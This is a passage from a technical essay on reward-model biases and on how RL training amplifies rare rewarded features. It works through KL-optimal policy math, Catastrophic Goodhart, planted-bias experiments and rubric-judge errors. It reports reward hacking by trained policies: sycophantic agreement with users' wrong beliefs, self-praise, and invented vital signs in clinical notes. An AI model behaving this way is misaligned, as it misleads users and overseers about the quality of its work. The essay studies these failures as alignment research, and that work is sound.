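The experiment doesn't yield a single recall figure. Each setting had ten trials, so a success rate of 5 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from 24% to 76%. The experiment also covered only the proposal step. Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably missed no obvious and pervasive bias, which seems fair for features that appear regularly in samples. Triple spacing appeared in none of the samples, and the search might never have reached it without the typo.

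The definition of a bias also leaves out features that nobody objects to. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 with every rewriter, but the judge's win rate was exactly 50%, so the phrase failed the final test for a bias. Excluding it is right for a developer looking for harmful preferences, but harmless features matter as much as harmful ones when assessing whether a list accounts for what raises the reward.

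The search also produces a written description of each bias it finds, so the bias is no longer unnamed. The results are evidence that lists written in advance leave things out, but this search, like Obj-Disco's, can't reveal features that can't be described in words.

### Answer order, hedging and the style of other models

The Skywork model from Wang and colleagues' study is not the only reward model with such biases. *One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, tested it alongside two smaller or differently built Skywork models, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on the language model DeBERTa. One experiment listed four possible answers in the question and varied the position of the correct one to see whether it still got the highest score. On grade-school mathematics, the Skywork model's accuracy differed by 24.3 percentage points between having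 the correct answer first and having it last. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap was 1.8 points. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option, while the others generally favoured the first. A policy can't rearrange the options in a user's question, so it can exploit this preference only by choosing the option in the favoured place more often.

A policy controls whether it hedges. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, the five reward models scored it above a confident wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. Some penalty is reasonable when the answer is right, but the reward models also tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge. A policy that doesn't know an answer would therefore usually earn more reward by sounding certain.

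Naming a feature, such as length, doesn't determine how a reward model treats it. Developers of the newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues padded correct solutions to mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480 and compared them with wrong solutions of ordinary length. The Allen Institute's model picked the correct solution 81.2% of the time before padding and 56.2% after. All three Skywork models also did worse with padded solutions, while the DeBERTa model did much better with them.

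The hardest preference to put on a list is for the style of particular language models. For each response, Fein and colleagues computed how probable it was under one model compared with nine others:

style score for model m = log-probability per byte under m − median of the same quantity under the other models

One study scored 4,800 responses on how typical their style was of each of ten language models, then correlated these scores with the rewards from five reward models. The correlations averaged only 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value, but some were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that was relatively typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The largest of these corresponds to about 14% of the variation in reward ranks.

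Quality could explain part of this. Qwen2.5-7B is stronger than Llama 2, a 2023 model, so text that resembles Qwen's may be better. The three Skywork models fit this explanation because they gave lower scores to text typical of Llama 2. The DeBERTa model fits it less well, because its scores rose with resemblance to Llama 2 and fell with resemblance to the newer Gemma 2 9B. Fein and colleagues didn't edit responses to change their style while holding quality fixed, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on hedging. "Resembles Qwen2.5-7B" is easy to write down, but a judge could hardly score it by reading a response, so Obj-Disco would probably discard it.

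### The highest- and lowest-scoring words

When answers are very short, researchers can score all of them instead of searching. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or word fragment, and each vocabulary has about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

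Two reward models from the same developer ranked tokens very differently. The first model's top tokens included "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "sonder", an obscure word for the realisation that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own. Its lowest-ranked tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence. The second model ranked "freedom" first and fragments of computer code near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness had a stronger effect on the first model and training for helpfulness had a stronger effect on the second.

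Both models also gave very low scores to words for groups of people. In the model that put "freedom" first, a plural noun for gay people scored second-lowest in the whole vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suggest this is probably because such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe responses that annotators rejected. If so, training for harmlessness, a named attribute, also created a penalty for any mention of the group, which no named attribute describes.

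Ten reward models ranked more than 7,000 people, things and concepts that visitors to a website had compared in pairs. Kendall's τ measures agreement between rankings and is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.29 between the models and the visitors and 0.55 between pairs of models. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it around 6,600th on average. Five of the ten models put "Unconditional love" first, and ArmoRM, the one with 19 named scores, put *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, and a score for a bare phrase may have little bearing on how a reward model treats that phrase inside a full answer.

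More common words also tended to score higher. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive the words were, this held in eight of the ten models for the "worst thing ever" but in only two for the "best thing ever". They suspect that the effect comes from the language model each reward model was built on. In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found more broadly that the values of ten leading reward models differ along several dimensions according to the base model. A preference that comes from pretraining may not show up in the preference comparisons, so an attribute list could miss it even if it fit those comparisons perfectly.

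### Why a named score is not pure

Unlisted features can also enter the reward through a listed attribute. Each of ArmoRM's 19 attribute scores is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 numbers inside an ordinary reward model. Training chooses the weights for "correctness" that best predict ratings of correctness. If length or a confident tone helps predict those ratings, the correctness score will include it.

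This can happen even if the ratings are perfect. Suppose that raters judge correctness without error and ignore length, but that correct answers are somewhat longer, with a correlation of 0.3. Suppose also that the 4,096 numbers record length exactly but correctness only as a signal with equal parts information and noise. With correctness and length both measured in standard deviations, the best linear prediction is:

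correctness score = 0.48 × (noisy correctness signal) + 0.16 × length

Length gets a third as much weight as the signal because it partly compensates for the signal's noise. If the signal were exact, length would get no weight. We would therefore expect the most contamination in attributes that are hard to judge from a response, such as factual accuracy. A policy could raise this score by writing more without being correct more often. Real human ratings also partly reflect length, which worsens the problem. ArmoRM's verbosity adjustment corrects only for a contaminant its designers had already named.

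Researchers who study concept-bottleneck models call this leakage. Such a model first scores an input on named concepts, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predicts a label, such as the species, from those concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out two forms, using mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

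leakage between concepts: I(predicted concept i; concept j) > I(true concept i; concept j)

leakage about the label: I(predicted concept i; label) > I(true concept i; label)

A "correctness" score that reveals more about length than true correctness does would be an example of leakage between concepts.

The cause is much the same as in the worked example. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) points out that a graded concept score is a projection of the input that preserves some of the input's other structure, so even uninformative concepts can lead to accurate labels. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) draws on a distinction between sufficient representations, which keep all the information about a concept, and minimal ones, which keep nothing else. Training a score to predict ratings rewards sufficiency but doesn't enforce minimality.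 Making the scores uncorrelated doesn't fully solve the problem, since *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that each could still encode several concepts.

Concept scores can leak even when they are accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage by predicting the label once from the model's concept scores and once from the true concept labels. If the model's scores predict the label better, they contain information beyond those concepts. One could test a reward model similarly by checking whether its predicted "correctness" tracks overall preference more closely than careful fact-checking does.

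Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having. Concept lists are usually incomplete, and a model whose scores contain only the listed concepts then can't predict the label well. Leakage can restore the accuracy, and with suitable training users can still correct a concept score and get a better prediction. This is a good argument for classifiers, but leakage is riskier in a reward model, because a policy trains against its scores and can exploit a correlation that was harmless in ordinary data. Still, removing every unlisted influence when the list is incomplete may leave a reward that predicts preferences badly.

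Direct evidence of leakage in ArmoRM is limited. Nadaf tested the model on small sets of paired responses and reported Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by its standard deviation. More confident wording raised the score (d = +2.40, two pairs), while length had almost no effect (d = −0.02, three pairs). Samples this small can't establish even the direction of an effect, and the test gave only an overall result, not one for each named score.

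Nadaf's larger samples are a little more informative. In ArmoRM, the internal directions that represent helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity all point partly the same way, with cosine similarities from 0.34 to 0.95, where 1 means an identical direction. The named scores could share content, but good responses also tend to be good in several ways at once. However, the parts of the network that contribute most to the score differ more between these four qualities in ArmoRM than in a single-score Skywork model, so naming the scores may have helped separate the qualities somewhat.

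### Before any policy trains

All these measurements are of reward models alone. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues trained a policy to see whether it would pick up the preferences they found, and Wang and colleagues warn that some of the favoured text may be too far from what a policy normally writes. This concern applies most clearly to the single-token results, because a policy that starts out writing fluent English is unlikely to answer with a fragment of code, however highly the reward model scores it.

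Training can reinforce only what the policy produces, so the last column of the table of ten biases is a rough guide to which ones training could reinforce. A third of the sampled answers about conspiracy theories already praised the user's vigilance, and a tenth of those about the model's consciousness claimed that it learns continuously. A policy that starts from similar behaviour would get extra reward for those habits from the first steps of training, but it could not be rewarded for triple spaces until it happened to produce them.

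## How training amplifies features that explain almost none of the reward

A feature can explain almost none of the variance in the reward and still end up in almost every answer. A policy has to produce the feature before training can reinforce it, but it doesn't have to produce it often. How common the feature becomes depends on how common it was at the start, how much it raises the reward, and how heavily training penalises drift from the starting policy.

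### The best policy under a drift penalty

Training tries to maximise the reward minus the drift penalty, β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), averaged over the policy's own responses. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If training could set the probability of every response freely, the best policy would be:

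π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Each response's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof, outlined below.

1. Take logarithms of the formula and rearrange it to get r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).
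2. Substitute this for r in the objective. The π_ref terms cancel, leaving β · log Z(x) minus β times the average of log( π(y|x) / π*(y|x) ).
3. Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so only the average can change. That average is the KL between π and π*, which is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

The result is much older than language models. Physicists call π* a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived related results in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered this result.

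When we compare two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels and only the gap between their rewards matters. In the egg example, the greeting added 0.40 to the reward. With β = 0.25, the best policy multiplies the odds of the version with the greeting over the one without it by exp(0.40 / 0.25), or about 5. People would choose the version with the greeting only about 60% of the time, so training can turn a mild human preference into a strong tendency in the policy.

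### When the residual behaves like ordinary noise

The numbers in this example and the next are illustrative. Suppose the reward is the sum of a part due to the named attributes and a residual. Across the starting policy's responses, the two are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 0.9 and 0.1, so the named attributes explain 90% of the reward's variance.

Reweighting a normal distribution by exp(value / β) raises its mean by its variance divided by β and leaves its spread unchanged. With β = 0.25, the best policy gains the following:

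| Part of the reward | Share of variance | Gain in reward | Gain in the part's own standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named part | 90% | 3.6 | 3.79 |
| Residual | 10% | 0.4 | 1.26 |

Each part's share of the reward gain equals its share of the variance. In this mild case, the explained share accurately indicates where the extra reward came from.

However, it understates how much the residual changes. After a shift of 1.26 standard deviations, the typical response has a residual that only about one in ten responses reached before training. If the residual were mostly flattery, the typical response would now be more flattering than about nine in ten were before training.

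This happens because the shift, measured in standard deviations, is proportional to the square root of the variance. A residual with a ninth of the named part's variance shifts by a third as many standard deviations, and one with a hundredth of the variance shifts by a tenth as many.

### When the residual contains a rare feature

Now suppose that the residual includes a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a favourite word. The starting policy uses it in a share p of its responses, it adds a bonus b to the reward, and it is independent of everything else that affects the reward. Under the best policy, its frequency is:

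new frequency = p · exp(b/β) / ( 1 − p + p · exp(b/β) )

Suppose a feature appears in 1 response in 1,000 (p = 0.001) and adds a bonus of 0.5 (b = 0.5) to the reward, which has a total variance of 1. The feature accounts for b² · p · (1 − p) of that variance, or about 0.025%, so no one would notice from an attribute list's fit that the feature was missing.

| Drift penalty β | Factor by which the feature's odds rise | New frequency |
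|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.10 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 96% |

Halving the penalty from 0.10 to 0.05 squares the factor, so a feature can go from occasional to nearly universal over a small range of penalties. In this example it reaches half of all responses when β is about 0.072. (Mentions of goblins, which became common in some released models, are a real example of a rare feature that spread.)

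Even after training, the feature contributes little to the reward. If the rest of the reward is normally distributed, the average reward rises by about 20 at β = 0.05, and the feature accounts for only about 0.5 of that. A second policy, trained on a reward that left out the feature, could achieve about 98% of the gain without learning the first policy's most conspicuous behavior. Obj-Disco's retrained policies, which reached over 90% of the original reward, could have lacked a behavior like this.

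The example's gain of 20 standard deviations is unrealistic. It would require responses far better than any policy could write, so real training would stop well short of the optimal policy. The factor in the table is correct for the optimal policy whatever the rest of the reward looks like, provided that the feature is independent of it, but it doesn't measure how close training gets to that policy.

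### Why a small share of variance is weak reassurance

The general rule is in terms of covariance. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that for any measurable behaviour g, moving from the starting policy to the best policy changes its average by:

change in g = Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z(x)

When the penalty is heavy, the change in a behaviour is approximately Cov(g, r) / β, where the covariance is taken over the starting policy's responses. How far the behaviour moves therefore depends on its correlation with the reward, but its share of the variance is the square of that correlation. The rare feature's correlation with the reward is small, at 0.016, and its share of the variance looks negligible, at 0.00025.

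When the penalty is light, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring responses. Shapira and colleagues point out that a behaviour can then spread even if it lowers the average reward, as long as a few of the responses that show it score extremely well. In that case, an audit based on average bonuses would wrongly suggest that training makes the behaviour less common.

The rule also applies to each prompt separately. A policy trained against the Skywork reward model could learn to use triple spaces in answers about conspiracy theories and avoid them in workplace emails. With β = 0.25 on that model's scale, the bonus of 2.37 for triple spaces in answers about conspiracy theories would multiply their odds by about 13,000. If one in a million of those answers had triple spaces before training, only 1.3% would have them afterward.

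Shapira and colleagues tested whether the sign of the reward gap predicts the direction of change. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

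They then had a different model write N responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As N increased, agreement with the user became more common on prompts where the reward model favoured it and less common on the others. The test supports the theory's prediction about the direction of change, but only for a behaviour researchers had already named.

Best-of-N selection, a substitute for training that takes less compute, also can't multiply the probability of any response by more than N. With N = 16, a feature found in 1 response in 1,000 can appear in at most 1.6% of selected responses, however large its reward bonus, whereas training can make it much more common. An audit that uses best-of-16 could therefore miss a feature that would later dominate in training.

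Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, come closest to a direct demonstration of the rare-feature example. They had Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, answer trivia questions after a user had expressed a wrong belief. They allowed only two responses, the correct answer or the user's, so they could calculate the best policy exactly. The starting model was wrong 3.1% of the time. When the judge rewarded agreement with the user and the drift penalty was β = 0.25, the best policy was wrong 37.7% of the time.

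Checking ordinary responses did little to fix this. The researchers corrected the judge on 256 responses from the starting model, only about eight of which would have been wrong, and the best policy was still wrong more than 33% of the time. The error rate fell to 2.1% when they drew the 256 responses from a distribution that included far more of what an optimised policy might write.

Dandapanthula and colleagues found the same pattern in real training. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to write clinical notes from doctors' conversations with patients, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge's criteria rewarded recording vital signs such as blood pressure, so it also gave credit for invented ones. The researchers had another model revise the criteria using eight labelled notes from the starting model. Training against the revised judge still increased the share of notes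 with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. The completeness score rose, while a stronger model's rating of the notes fell from 0.651 to 0.563.

Recording vital signs was a named criterion, so these notes gained reward from an error in scoring the list. Whether or not the overvalued feature is named, the reward looks accurate on a sample of ordinary responses because the responses it overvalues are rare in that sample.

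### Extreme errors and untested features

The mild example assumed normally distributed residuals, so very large ones were extremely unlikely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. It proves that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the starting model arbitrarily close to zero, while being no more useful than that model.

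Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. The starting policy then scores above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A new policy that does so once in 1,000 responses, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by about 1.5 with a KL divergence of 0.013 from the starting policy. A policy that instead scores above a million once in a million responses gets the same gain with a KL of about 0.00003. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 1.5 would require a KL of at least 1.1.

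Z(x) is infinite here, so every policy can be improved on and the derivation of the best policy fails. The variance share fails too. Someone who sampled 10,000 responses from the starting policy would almost certainly see none of the extreme scores and would conclude that the residual was small.

Researchers have found little sign of such errors in the reward models they have checked. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a language model, and the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, would score very highly. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would reach a KL of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. They couldn't search every possible sequence, and the reward models are now old.

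However, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also found that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. They therefore had to stretch the rewards artificially to test their remedy, which replaces KL with Rényi divergence to penalise large increases in any response's probability more severely. They proved that this limits the gain from heavy-tailed errors, and in their experiments it kept the training reward more closely in line with a stronger reward model's scores.

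A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a LessWrong post that presented an earlier version of Kwa and colleagues' result, objected that a policy would have to produce some of the extreme responses during training to learn from them, and that developers could easily spot those responses by their huge rewards. The reply accepted the criticism and changed a claim that detecting such a policy could be "impossible" to "difficult". The remaining concern was about future training methods that are harder to inspect. The objection is strong for current systems, but it doesn't apply to the rare feature with a bonus of 0.5, because no single response containing it has an unusual reward.

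Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the drift penalty raises quality without limit. But they consider independence unrealistic, and they give an example in which the result fails without it. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of average quality have random errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have none. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but nearly all of the highest scores go to mediocre responses. They think this kind of dependence explains why policies trained against light-tailed reward models still get worse when training goes on too long.

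The variance share can also mislead when a feature never varied in the preference data and so explains none of people's choices. If a reward model gives such a feature a bonus of 0.5 by accident, perhaps because of its base model, the rare-feature formula applies in full.

### Planting a bias and watching for it

In ordinary training, researchers don't know all the preferences hidden in a reward, so they can't tell how often policies exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding the preferences themselves. Their training environment, CHERRL, uses this reward:

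reward = clean score + α · b

A language model judge with a rubric gives the clean score. A second judge sets b to 1 if the response has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus. The first judge has biases of its own, but across responses from 24 training steps, its scores differed from those of two of the researchers by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions to follow, and on HealthBench, a dataset of medical questions. On each dataset they tested four features in separate runs, with a bonus of 0.5:

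- particular wording, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or a "feel free" closing on HealthBench
- a warm or polite closing
- praise for the response itself
- a fixed three-part format

The researchers dated the onset of hacking to the first training step at which two things were true. The average reward had risen above the clean score by a set amount, and the feature appeared in a set share of the top-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common answer. Six of the eight runs showed hacking:

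| Dataset | Feature | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular wording | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular wording | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

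The other two runs, with the polite closing on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench, showed no hacking before training ended.

Hacking reduced what the policies gained from training. On a separate test of instruction following, the starting model scored 31.7 and a policy trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, while the three hacking policies scored from 23.7 to 27.3. The effect was less severe on HealthBench, where training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policy that learned self-praise fell to 36.1, but the other two hacking policies scored slightly above the starting model.

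### How soon hacking starts and how fast it spreads

Wang and colleagues distinguish discoverability, which is how soon a policy starts to exploit a bias, from exploitability, which is how quickly the behaviour then spreads. They suggest that discoverability depends on whether the feature tends to accompany good work early in training. The odds ratio in the table measures this over the first 60 steps:

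odds ratio = (odds of the feature in successful responses) / (odds of the feature in unsuccessful responses)

A response counts as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. An odds ratio near 0.5, as for self-praise, means the odds of finding the feature are about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones. Under the covariance rule, this could delay hacking, because if self-praising responses tend to be worse, their lower clean scores cancel some of the bonus. Training reinforces features that accompany good work along with the work itself.

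The table fits this idea, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between odds ratio and onset. But six runs are too few to rule out chance, and both very late onsets come from self-praise, which may differ from the other features in other ways.

The odds ratio may have some influence on the order in which policies discover biases, but it doesn't reliably predict it. Wang and colleagues also varied the bonus for two of the runs and report that features with lower odds ratios still took longer to discover, but their published figures contradict this. With a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0, the three-part format had a higher odds ratio than the particular wording on HealthBench, yet its onset came nearly 200 steps later.

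A better explanation for the late onset of the three-part format may be that the policy has more difficulty producing it. When Wang and colleagues asked the starting model for each feature, it produced the wording every time, the polite closing 98.7% of the time, and self-praise 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. The format also spread much more slowly once hacking began. In the other five runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of onset, while the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%.

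| Bonus | HealthBench wording: onset | Steps from 20% to 60% | VerInstruct format: onset | Steps from 20% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 | 29 | 316 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 18 | 301 | 140 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 20 | 262 | 143 |

A larger bonus made hacking appear earlier in both cases but had little effect on how fast the format spread. The small effect is surprising because the bonus is in the exponent of the formula for the best policy. GRPO, the training algorithm Wang and colleagues used, may be responsible. It scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt, and its standard version divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. When the bonus accounts for most of those differences, doubling it hardly changes the update. These results don't refute the formula, because it predicts how common a feature should be at the end, while they measure how quickly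 a policy gets there.

Hacking may also be easier in CHERRL than elsewhere, because the second judge adds a bonus of 0.5, half the full range of the clean score, whenever it detects the feature. A natural bias may be smaller and less consistent.

### Why an available bonus may go unused

The two runs without hacking are the clearest evidence that a bonus alone isn't enough to cause it. The same preference for polite closings, with the same bonus, led to hacking by step 68 on HealthBench but to none on VerInstruct. The starting model could write such a closing almost every time it was asked, so it didn't lack the ability. Wang and colleagues suggest that it rarely wrote one unprompted when following instructions, and that longer training might have led to hacking, but they didn't train for longer to check.

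A sampling calculation makes their explanation plausible. Suppose training samples 256 responses per step. A feature found in one response in a thousand then appears about once every four steps, which gives training regular chances to reinforce it. A feature found in one response in a million will probably never appear in 300 steps. The formula for the best policy treats both features as available from the start, and it predicts that both will dominate the responses if the penalty is low enough.

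*Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) reports a run of this size, in which a policy was trained only on a judge's verdicts. The run had no drift penalty, so in theory nothing prevented the policy from reaching the highest available reward. A loophole counted as exploited if wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge became at least five percentage points more common in two consecutive evaluations. The researchers had seeded the policies in the other main runs with loophole behaviour beforehand, but not this one. It produced only 5 loophole responses in 76,800 samples and exploited no loopholes.

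How often a policy hacks at the start of training doesn't alone determine how soon hacking dominates either. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict the onset of hacking before training begins, found that some policies that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach that point, while some that rarely hacked discovered an exploit and amplified it quickly. The timing also varied widely for the same starting policy under different training recipes, which include prompt order, learning rate and the number of responses sampled.

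A policy can therefore exploit a hidden preference in its reward, but the preference doesn't predict what the policy will learn. A strong preference for something the policy never writes might have no effect, while a much weaker one for a phrase it already uses could put that phrase in most of its answers. Before training, a developer can estimate how much the reward favors a feature and how often the policy already produces it, but has to look at the trained policy's responses to find out which preferences it exploited.

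## What policies trained on written criteria exploit

Policies trained on rubrics often learn to write answers that score well but that other judges consider worse than the untrained model's. This happens even though a rubric names everything that is meant to earn points. If attribute lists can ever account for what a policy exploits, they should do so when the reward comes from a rubric.

Suppose a user describes chest pain spreading to the left arm, and the rubric has three criteria of equal weight: the answer tells the user to call an ambulance now, names possible causes, and explains what tests to expect. A bad answer can score well by three routes:

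- Judge error: the answer suggests seeing a doctor if the pain continues, and the judge accepts that as telling the user to call an ambulance.
- Omission: the answer meets all three criteria but also recommends a dangerous home remedy, which no criterion mentions.
- Compensation: the answer never mentions an ambulance but covers causes and tests well, so it earns two-thirds of the points.

In the split-reward notation, a judge error is a wrong value for one of the a's, an omission is a missing a, and compensation comes from the combining rule C.

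### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to separate judge error from omission. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt set had two main runs, one with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini is cheap enough to grade every answer in training. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models.

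Three newer models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as a reference panel and were not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed with the majority on about 92% of criteria in both domains.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the policy's answers to 300 test prompts and looked for new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet 25 steps earlier. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel judges rejected it:

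share of wrong new credits = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits)

Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points when trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge.

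The starting level of 39% isn't good evidence of exploitation. A judge can give inconsistent verdicts on a borderline answer, so new credits will contain more errors than verdicts in general, even before the policy has learned anything. Part of the rise could also come from real improvements running out while the inconsistency continues.

Wavering can't easily explain the change in scores, though. In the medical run with the weak judge, the reward computed from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the weak judge's own reward kept rising. On HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, the score of the policy trained with the weak judge similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

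*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same divergence with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B, although it also used RubricHub's medical rubrics and GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. On a difficult subset of HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini's score for the policy rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. If the stronger judge were only too strict, its scores would have been lower by a constant amount throughout training, so strictness alone can't explain the decline.

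Wang and colleagues planted a bias in the judge in CHERRL to produce such a divergence, but here the judge's ordinary mistakes were enough. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* why mistakes matter more in training than in evaluation. When a judge grades a fixed set of answers, its mistakes only add noise, but in training any systematic mistake gives the policy an incentive to exploit it.

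### The mistakes that earn credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 wrong new credits from their four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and described the mistake in a sentence that left out the subject matter. The descriptions fell into three types of similar size:

- Partial satisfaction (36.0%): the criterion has several parts and the judge accepts some of them. For example, it requires three symptoms with an explanation of each, and the answer only lists them.
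- Unstated content (34.6%): the judge fills in something the answer never said, such as the reason for a recommendation.
- Loose matching (29.4%): the judge accepts a related but different idea, or checks only that the answer is on the right topic.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. As training went on, the policies benefited more often from the same kinds of mistakes rather than discovering new ones.

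When the judge accepts a loose match to a listed criterion, it is in effect scoring an unlisted attribute, such as "touches on the right subject", under that criterion's name. This resembles the leakage in reward models with named scores.

The estimate of how many of these credits were wrong depends on the panel's accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the judges against medical and science experts using macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy on passes and on failures and has a maximum of 100. Panel members scored from 79.4 to 81.3. The strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it matched the experts about as well as the panel did. Some of the 15% to 28% of its new credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been correct. The weak judge's scores were not much lower, at 76.3 and 74.5. However, the experts had labelled answers from older models that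 hadn't trained against either judge, so this test couldn't detect mistakes that become common only in training.

A panel of three judges also protects less than three independent opinions would. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that juries of diverse judges did not help in its tests, possibly because the judges made mistakes on the same items.

### What the rubrics left out

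To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the base model's answers on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The same three models judged the same answers both times, so differences in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal.

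The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall:

| Dimension | Base model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

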